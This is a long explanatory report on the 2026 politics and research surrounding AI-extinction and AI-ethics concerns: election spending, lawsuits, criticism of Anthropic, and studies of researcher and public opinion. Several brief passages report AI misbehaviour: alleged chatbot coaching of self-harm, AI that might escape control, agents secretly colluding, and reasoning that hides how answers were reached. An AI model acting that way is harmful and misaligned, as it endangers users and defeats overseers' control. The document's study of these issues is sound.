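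Public First, a well-funded group, supported candidates who wanted to regulate AI. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). When it was published, two of the races in which Public First's main rival, Leading the Future, had backed candidates were still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Stricter rules for AI | Light federal rules |
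| Some of its funders | Anthropic | Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman |
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future has the better record partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. In its best-known victory, in June, it helped defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047.

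Anthropic gave $40 million to the Public First network in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. That equals nearly two-thirds of what the group says it spent on the elections. A campaigner at Demand Progress Action, which wants less money in politics, told the magazine he would prefer that neither fund existed but was glad some of the money was on the side of regulation. Candidates who took the help may find it awkward to regulate Anthropic.

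### The November lawsuit

Nine days after the election, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, seeking limits on AI that Congress had not imposed. The groups were Public Citizen, a consumer organisation; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, which are both concerned with the dangers of AI. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), they want an immediate order forbidding each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its best current one.

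No American law bans superintelligence, so the groups relied on California's general ban on unfair competition, in its Business and Professions Code. Unfair competition can include business practices that break other laws or offend public policy. The groups argue that the companies endanger public health, create a public nuisance and interfere with other people's computers. To show that they have been harmed themselves, they claim they had to divert money and staff from other work, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports. The complaint also cites a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own.

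Much of the evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly, and a statement in an Anthropic filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".

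Critics have often called such remarks advertising, but lawyers are now using them as admissions. The lawsuit also seeks to hold AI companies to existing laws, as Gebru has long recommended. It will still be hard to win, because the judge would have to accept that a danger nobody can measure justifies freezing a large industry, and that an unfair-competition law is the right tool for it.

The consumer and child-safety groups brought a record of protecting the public to the case, and the AI-risk groups supplied the main argument. However, the freeze the four groups are asking for is closer to what campaigners focused on extinction want, because it would leave today's chatbots on sale, including any that harm children.

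Other lawsuits cover more of both concerns. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes lawsuits that eight states brought against OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached people, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. The states want financial penalties for this, and an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

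### The MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published the MisAnthropic Statement, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good" (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026).

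About 80 prominent people signed at first, and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon among the signatories. Soares also signed, according to The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary. Verdon wants AI to advance faster and Soares wants it to stop, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

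The main charges concern Anthropic's promises. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* explains that in February the company had dropped a commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic warns that AI systems that can build their own successors might escape control, but it told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The Center also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

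A leaked draft bill from Anthropic made its critics angrier. It would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules, one of the things the 99–1 vote had prevented. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts Amodei's long reply to one critic, in which he pointed to sacrifices the company had made for safety or principle, such as supporting California's SB 53, delaying its Mythos model, filtering out dangerous biology, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and quarrelling with the Defense Department. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were substantial. They are good evidence that the company is more careful than it has to be, but they don't show that it is careful enough to build what it says it is building.

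People from both strands distrust Anthropic, but for different reasons. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, objects to it building superintelligence and thinks its reputation for safety is the problem. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she calls it perhaps not the most evil of the AI developers but "the most insidious", because it has persuaded people that somebody can build superintelligence safely. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also says that Anthropic has used safety as a "veneer" for marketing. She says its policies have always focused too much on distant catastrophes and neglected the ordinary errors of today's chatbots.

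### Does Anthropic pay for the field?

In the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, the organisers of the statement claim that Anthropic's leadership built most of the network of AI safety organisations and is "roughly its sole funder". They say researchers therefore keep quiet for fear of losing grants or jobs.

This is wrong about where the money has come from. Open Philanthropy's $330 million of AI grants up to 2023 came from a Facebook fortune. The Center for AI Safety itself has received several million dollars of it. Jaan Tallinn made his money from Skype and cryptocurrency. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Pro-Human Assembly, received a cryptocurrency gift that it valued at about $665 million.

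Still, the ties to Anthropic are close. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in the company, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, joined it in 2025.

The claim may also become truer. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. At the launch valuation, each one per cent of the company they own would produce $12 billion in donations, about 36 times Open Philanthropy's AI grants up to 2023. Much of the money may go to other causes, but a researcher who hopes for a grant in three years' time has a reason to avoid offending the donors now, though more than 1,000 people still signed.

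### Should one company stop alone?

Some of the quarrels over Anthropic are about tactics. The blogger Scott Alexander uses "SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for the view that a company, or even a country, worried about superintelligence should stop building it whatever its rivals do, and that employees of AI companies should quit. He supports a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen. If it doesn't, he wants the leading companies to employ as many people as possible who take the danger seriously, and he thinks SURA drives those people out.

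Invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a global pause, a pause prevents catastrophe, and the risk without one is 20 per cent, the total risk is 18 per cent. If SURA raises the chance of a pause to 15 per cent, but the loss of careful staff raises the risk without one to 25 per cent, the total rises to about 21 per cent. But if the risk without a pause starts at 95 per cent, and losing careful staff raises it only to 96, the same campaign cuts the total from about 86 per cent to 82. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless therefore have much more reason to favour SURA.

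In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz replies that people who quit while raising the alarm have obviously made a difference. The attention Coxon got supports him, though it has not yet led to a law. Mowshowitz also thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

Ordinary supporters disagree about tactics just as much. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes an October picnic in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The organiser chose the park hoping that people from the two companies might meet there and work out a deal. One guest thought that safety was an engineering problem, and another, who had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month, wanted a complete stop. A third had turned down nearly $200,000 a year at Amazon for a safety fellowship at a third of the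 pay. He thought companies should be liable for their systems, as owners of dangerous animals are for their animals.

### A broad coalition or a narrow one

The larger dispute is about what the movement should ask the public to support. Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, wants a coalition built on concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He thinks these problems all arise because a few unaccountable billionaires have too much power, and that fear of extinction will never draw large crowds to a protest. Sherman, who now runs two campaign groups, says his main concern is extinction but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". In a poll that Transformer cites, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

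Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a movement that takes up everybody's concerns will end up dropping the issue of extinction, and that popular policies, such as a moratorium on data centres, are not always good ones. In his view, the movement's best assets are respected experts and a public that vaguely favours regulation, and a clumsy campaign could ruin both. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, disagrees. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she argues that involving the public is not very dangerous, and that too little regulation would be far worse than too much.

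Data centres are a good test of Leicht's worry. In September the House was due to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would shield households from the electricity costs of new data centres. If Congress passes such a law, many of the people who voted against data centres in November will have what they wanted, but there will still be no rule about self-improving AI. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) notes that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, now supports a national moratorium on data centres. Companies would find a moratorium harder to avoid than a local ban, but they could still build abroad.

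A few politicians in the coalition want more than this. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator-elect from Michigan, favours a pause in AI development. So the midterms may have helped the movement to prevent extinction by electing people who already support it, even if most of their voters chose them for other reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor would build a coalition without the extinction argument. They agree with the movement that governments spend far too little on preventing disasters. A report just before the COVID pandemic estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for a pandemic by spending one to two dollars per person per year, but few did. They would also have governments prepare for cyberattacks and the slow decay of institutions such as the press, which AI can make worse without becoming superintelligent. But they also describe how little attention the summer's hacks received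 until Coxon talked about extinction, which is a difficulty for their approach. Extinction gets more attention and data centres win more votes, but neither is quite the subject they want governments to act on.

The case for a broad coalition is strongest where one rule would help everyone in it. Outside inspections, public reports of accidents and legal liability would be useful to parents, workers and people who fear extinction. A freeze on more capable models would not help all of them. 80,000 Hours, which used to concentrate on advising talented graduates, now tells voters on its podcast that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do today. This should reassure people who like ChatGPT, but it also means that a freeze would not address complaints about ChatGPT itself.

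## What studies show about the two strands

People in both strands have made confident claims about how the strands affect each other, usually without checking them. A few researchers have now tested the claims that the strands hardly work together and that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. Nobody seems to have properly tested the claim that one strand has overshadowed the other, but scattered figures allow a rough comparison.

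### Who works with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied which researchers write papers together. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Papers that matched only safety terms counted as "pure" safety, those that matched only ethics terms as "pure" ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified each researcher the same way, based on all of that researcher's papers.

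They then measured homophily, the share of collaborations in which both people belong to the same group. Imagine five safety researchers and five ethics researchers who have written ten papers in pairs. Five papers have two safety authors, three have two ethics authors, and two have one of each. Eight of the ten collaborations are within one field, so homophily is 80 per cent. If everybody had picked a partner at random, it would be around 44 per cent, because 20 of the 45 possible pairs are in the same field.

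Roytburg and Miller found a high homophily of 83.1 per cent, but this figure seems to leave out mixed authors. This part of the study covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51 per cent of them were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report homophily of 73.5 per cent for safety authors alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors alone. The three figures fit together exactly if one ignores every collaboration with a mixed author.

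Ignoring them can make a big difference. Suppose five more people join the small example, all of whom publish in both fields, and they write ten papers with the specialists. Now only eight of the 20 collaborations stay within one field, or 40 per cent, although the original ten people work with one another exactly as before. So specialists in one field rarely write with specialists in the other, but many researchers are not specialists. (The 51 per cent may be too high, since one stray keyword can make an author mixed.)

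Roytburg and Miller also claim that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety specialists to ethics specialists, and found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors appeared in 88.1 per cent of the chains. When they kept the same network but assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so nearly all of the concentration has nothing to do with the divide between the fields. Such concentration is common in the sciences, because a few people write many papers with many colleagues.

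The chains do show a modest gap between the fields. A chain of five steps or fewer connects 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics specialist, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels were assigned at random. The figure is 23.6 per cent for two safety specialists but only 15.0 per cent for two ethics specialists. An ethics specialist is therefore slightly more likely to have a short chain to a given safety specialist than to another ethics specialist, which is odd if the quarrel between the fields is the main thing keeping people apart.

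### Safety papers that have nothing to do with extinction

The study is also an imperfect guide to the extinction strand because its safety terms cover more than extinction. They include "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules), "explainability" and "testing". The instructions to the language model describe a new method for making language models less likely to produce harmful content as an example of a safety paper. An engineer who teaches a chatbot not to insult people could therefore count as a pure safety researcher without having thought about extinction. The lists also overlap, with "AI transparency" on one and "transparency" on the other.

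On the other hand, Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and blog posts. Ahmed and her colleagues found that people worried about extinction work out many of their ideas on web forums, so Roytburg and Miller's data may be missing the members of that strand who are furthest from AI ethics. The 83.1 per cent figure could understate or overstate the divide between people who fear extinction and people who study discrimination.

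Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closer to covering the extinction strand in their March 2026 study of 3,550 papers. They took many of their 1,780 safety papers from particular organisations, including MIRI and Bostrom's former institute in Oxford. Even in this collection, the papers most often dealt with badly designed or specified systems. Typical problems were models that had learned their training examples too closely and tests that did not measure what they were supposed to.

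### Problems in common

One of the two researchers read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned each paper up to three labels for the risks it discussed. Some risks appeared almost entirely in one field, while others appeared in both.

| Mostly in ethics papers | In both | Mostly in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Software that manages workers | Systems whose decisions nobody can explain | AI that improves itself |
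| People with no way to appeal against an automated decision | Unreliable benchmarks | Outsiders who tamper with an AI agent's reward signals |
| Companies collecting data without consent | Weak or uncoordinated regulation | AI agents that secretly cooperate with each other |
| Unequal environmental damage | Deliberate misuse | A model whose written reasoning does not match how it reached its answer |

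Researchers in the two fields may want different things from the same work. Suppose a benefits agency's program turns down a claim. An ethics researcher would usually want an explanation that the claimant can use to appeal, or that shows who is responsible for a mistake. A safety researcher is more likely to look inside the program for the cause of the mistake, to prevent another. The fields' tools overlap, and each field could help the other. But ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in the research, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this almost completely absent from safety research.

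The wording of the two sets of papers has grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. This might mean that the fields are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it might also reflect researchers in both fields using the same chatbots to edit their writing.

They describe four ways of handling the divide:

- **Radical confrontation:** each side tries to discredit the other, for instance by attacking its founders' motives.
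- **Disengagement:** people avoid the disagreement, often by saying that they would rather get on with the technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** the two sides share a conference but sit on separate panels, with one handling fairness and the other alignment.
- **Critical bridging:** they say openly where they disagree, and work together on problems that both care about.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging, though they accept that confrontation can be useful when a compromise would weaken the rules. They have a good case, given the shared problems in the table. But they deliberately left out money, corporate influence and philosophical disagreements, and much of the quarrel has been about those, including Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru.

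### Headlines about extinction

The best test of the distraction argument so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 3,000 Americans and Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

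In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would react to the subject rather than the writing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely these harms are within ten years, and how serious they would be.

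The table gives the change in the average rating among people who read about extinction.

| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

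Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four of these would be likely to look significant by luck alone, so the researchers applied a stricter standard. Both figures in the top row and the 0.18 in the second row meet that standard. The headlines therefore made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, in one experiment, more worried about present harms as well.

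The fall of 0.42 in the last row is the strongest support for the distraction argument. It narrowly misses the stricter standard, and the larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to support a broader claim that concern about one danger from AI tends to increase concern about others. The results support this only loosely, since the one clear increase in concern about present harms was too weak in the third experiment to rule out chance. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the discussion of long-term risks was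 "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### From worries to budgets

An experiment on what individuals worry about cannot show what happens to money, news space or legislators' time. A person can rate both dangers ten out of ten, but these resources are limited, so giving more to one danger can mean giving less to the other. Suppose a parliamentary committee has 20 days of hearings a year and spends 15 of them on discrimination. If its members become worried about extinction and give it eight days, they have to take at least three from discrimination. Discrimination then loses at least a fifth of its hearing time, even if every member is as worried about it as before.

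The opposite could also happen, if the alarm persuaded parliament to give the committee ten extra days. The experiments can't show which is more common. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same point, that the findings count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also saw only five headlines on one occasion, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

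Records of what institutions did would be better evidence, but it is hard to separate cause from effect in them. Some critics argue that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the rush to build more powerful systems then made people worry about extinction. If so, the alarm and the hype would rise together even if the alarm had no effect on the hype.

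### Attention after 2023

An AI-governance researcher who leans towards the extinction strand compared Google searches before and after the public warnings of spring 2023. Searches for most critics and organisations concerned with present harms held steady or rose. People searched more for Meredith Whittaker and the AI Now Institute, for example, though slightly less for Emily Bender. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose, while searches for autonomous weapons fell.

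The study then used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally. For most subjects, there was no clear effect either way. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches about copyright were 0.3 standard deviations lower than they would otherwise have been, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League were 0.3 higher. The model assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely because a big product launch or a popular documentary could drive both.

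Grants from the Ford Foundation also rose. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over two in August 2023. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the August grants may not reflect the effect of the warning in May. But the increases are evidence against a sudden collapse in support.

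The public may have paid too little attention to AI's dangers for either strand to take much of it from the other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley summit, which campaigners tend to remember as turning points in public awareness. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Ministers and editors can still take up a subject that few people look up online, and some ministers did after Bletchley.

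The two strands also competed for attention with AI's economic effects. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of Bloomberg reporting from September 2026, attention had gone mainly to AI's economic promise and dangers for most of the previous two years. Extinction returned to prominence after the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

### Jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings would make people act. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the consultancy Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. All three organisations appear on a paper that treats the danger of extinction as real, so their study is advice from sympathisers on how to win support.

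In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey testing 18 messages on six themes, to find out what might lead someone to sign a petition or contact a politician. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Unlike the rating scales in the Zurich experiments, this method forces people to choose between messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, the last of which did worst overall. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

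Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate how fast things grow when they keep doubling, and find it hard to care about an event unlike anything in their own lives. These are reasonable guesses, but the test does not show which is right. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a subject. One bad line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", pulled down the score for mental health, and a better line about extinction might have scored higher. Coxon's thread, posted eleven months later, did hold people's attention.

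The result is awkward for both strands because neither extinction nor inequality was among the winning themes. The six themes also did not include discrimination or surveillance, the subjects on which researchers of societal harms built their field. Either strand can take up the winning themes, and campaigners from both had done so by the midterm elections.

### What AI researchers believe

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest survey of researchers' views on extinction, which it has repeated since 2016. The main question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

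AI Impacts released the fourth round of its survey of researchers in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3. A few very worried researchers pull up the mean; five answers of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent, for example, would produce almost the same figures. The researchers answered in December 2024, so neither Coxon's resignation, which came in the same month as the results, nor the summer's break-ins influenced their answers.

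AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 per cent replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of those who answered gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. The true share among everyone invited could range from about 5 per cent, if all those who didn't reply would have given a chance below 10 per cent, to about 95 per cent, if they would all have given at least 10 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot show where the true share lies between them.

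Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round of the survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some ask respondents to assume that machines can outperform humans at every task. If other sceptics also declined, the average answer is too high.

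AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group keeps the survey's subject out of the invitation, pays people to respond and sends many reminders. These steps should stop worried researchers from being the only ones who open the survey, but a sceptic can still read the questions and leave. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, since they now publish less, and it is not obvious which way that would skew the results.

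The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the latest round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later, though the two events sound nearly the same. People this unsure about when such machines will arrive probably don't have a precise idea of the chance that the machines will kill everyone.

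Even so, the survey suggests that the fear extends beyond a small circle. People in that circle are more worried than other researchers, but by less than one might expect. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of a 25 per cent chance that humanity would be extinct or permanently disempowered before 2100.

Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their estimate was also about 10 per cent. He does not treat this as independent support, because the models' training data probably included discussion of the surveys.

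### What researchers worry about most

Other surveys seem to contradict AI Impacts' findings. Ananya Karanam, of University College London, reports one in which only 3 per cent of AI researchers said they worried most about an out-of-control AI threatening human existence. Malicious use was the top worry for 11 per cent and misinformation for 9 per cent, though no concern dominated.

Both survey results can be right. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen. But quoting only one of the surveys can make researchers look either terrified of extinction or unconcerned about it.

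In a late 2025 study, 272 experts chose which three of 24 kinds of risk worried them most for the years up to 2030. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 per cent, followed by the concentration of power with 24 and disinformation with 22. The short time frame tends to favour familiar dangers, because many people who fear superintelligence expect it later.

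Several of these answers don't clearly belong to either strand. Using AI to help a government watch its opponents is a societal harm, and it may also be an existential one if the result is permanent. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* give a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI advances rapidly, two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040.

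*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quoted experts on the main misconception about catastrophe. One thought the biggest risk was that people would rule it out as impossible. Another said the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

People may agree more about what to do than about the danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could favour this out of concern about extinction, or about jobs or disinformation.

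### What the public believes

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of AI. YouGov surveys a standing panel of volunteers, so it has no response rate comparable to AI Impacts' 10 per cent.

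"Somewhat likely" is a vague phrase, and some people may have chosen it for a danger they would put at one in ten. In the same survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Believing that humans may go extinct apparently does not stop people from using chatbots.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI below the problems of war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People were more worried when asked about AI's effect on something they already cared about. Sixty per cent were concerned about its effect on human relationships, and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs.

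### Which strand is ahead

Whether one strand has overshadowed the other depends on the area. The table gives the most recent figures for each, some of which are three years old.

| Area | Figures | Which strand is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | In Silva's count, safety made up 6.4% of papers at ten leading conferences in 2025, more than ethics. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 pure safety and 2,959 pure ethics papers for 2020–2025 | Safety, recently, though many of its papers are not about extinction |
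| Philanthropic money | Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in AI grants by 2023. Ten foundations promised over $200 million for present harms and the public interest that November | Probably extinction |
| Staff | No comparable count | Unknown |
| News coverage | No comparable count of articles. Insider.gr describes a swing from economics to extinction in summer 2026 | Extinction, since that summer |
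| Enacted law | No full count. California passed more than a dozen AI laws in September 2024 while its governor vetoed SB 1047, then passed the narrower SB 53 in 2025 | Societal harms |
| Public concern | Jobs and children came first and extinction last in the tests by Trippenbach and colleagues | Societal harms |

Open Philanthropy's figure counts grants it had already made, while the ten foundations' figure is a pledge with no stated timeline. Universities pay many researchers on societal harms as ordinary lecturers in law or sociology, and AI companies pay many of the people who work on alignment. The table includes none of these salaries. If Anthropic's founders give away their shares as promised, the extinction strand's lead in donations could grow very large.

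A count of staff would have the same problem as the count of papers. Someone would have to decide whether an engineer who stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb belongs to the extinction strand, the societal-harms strand or neither. Counting the companies' safety teams in the extinction strand could make it look several times larger.

Laws are even harder to count, because a short ban on one kind of deepfake and the entire EU AI Act would each count as one. Far more pages of law deal with AI's current effects on people than with extinction risk. But the extinction strand has won some legislation too, in SB 53 and the European rules for the most powerful models.

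Even if one strand is ahead, it may not have held the other back. To test whether attention to extinction has slowed action on societal harms, researchers could compare what legislatures did about hiring software after holding hearings on extinction with what similar legislatures did without such hearings. American states differ enough in their timing to make this possible, but nobody seems to have tried it.
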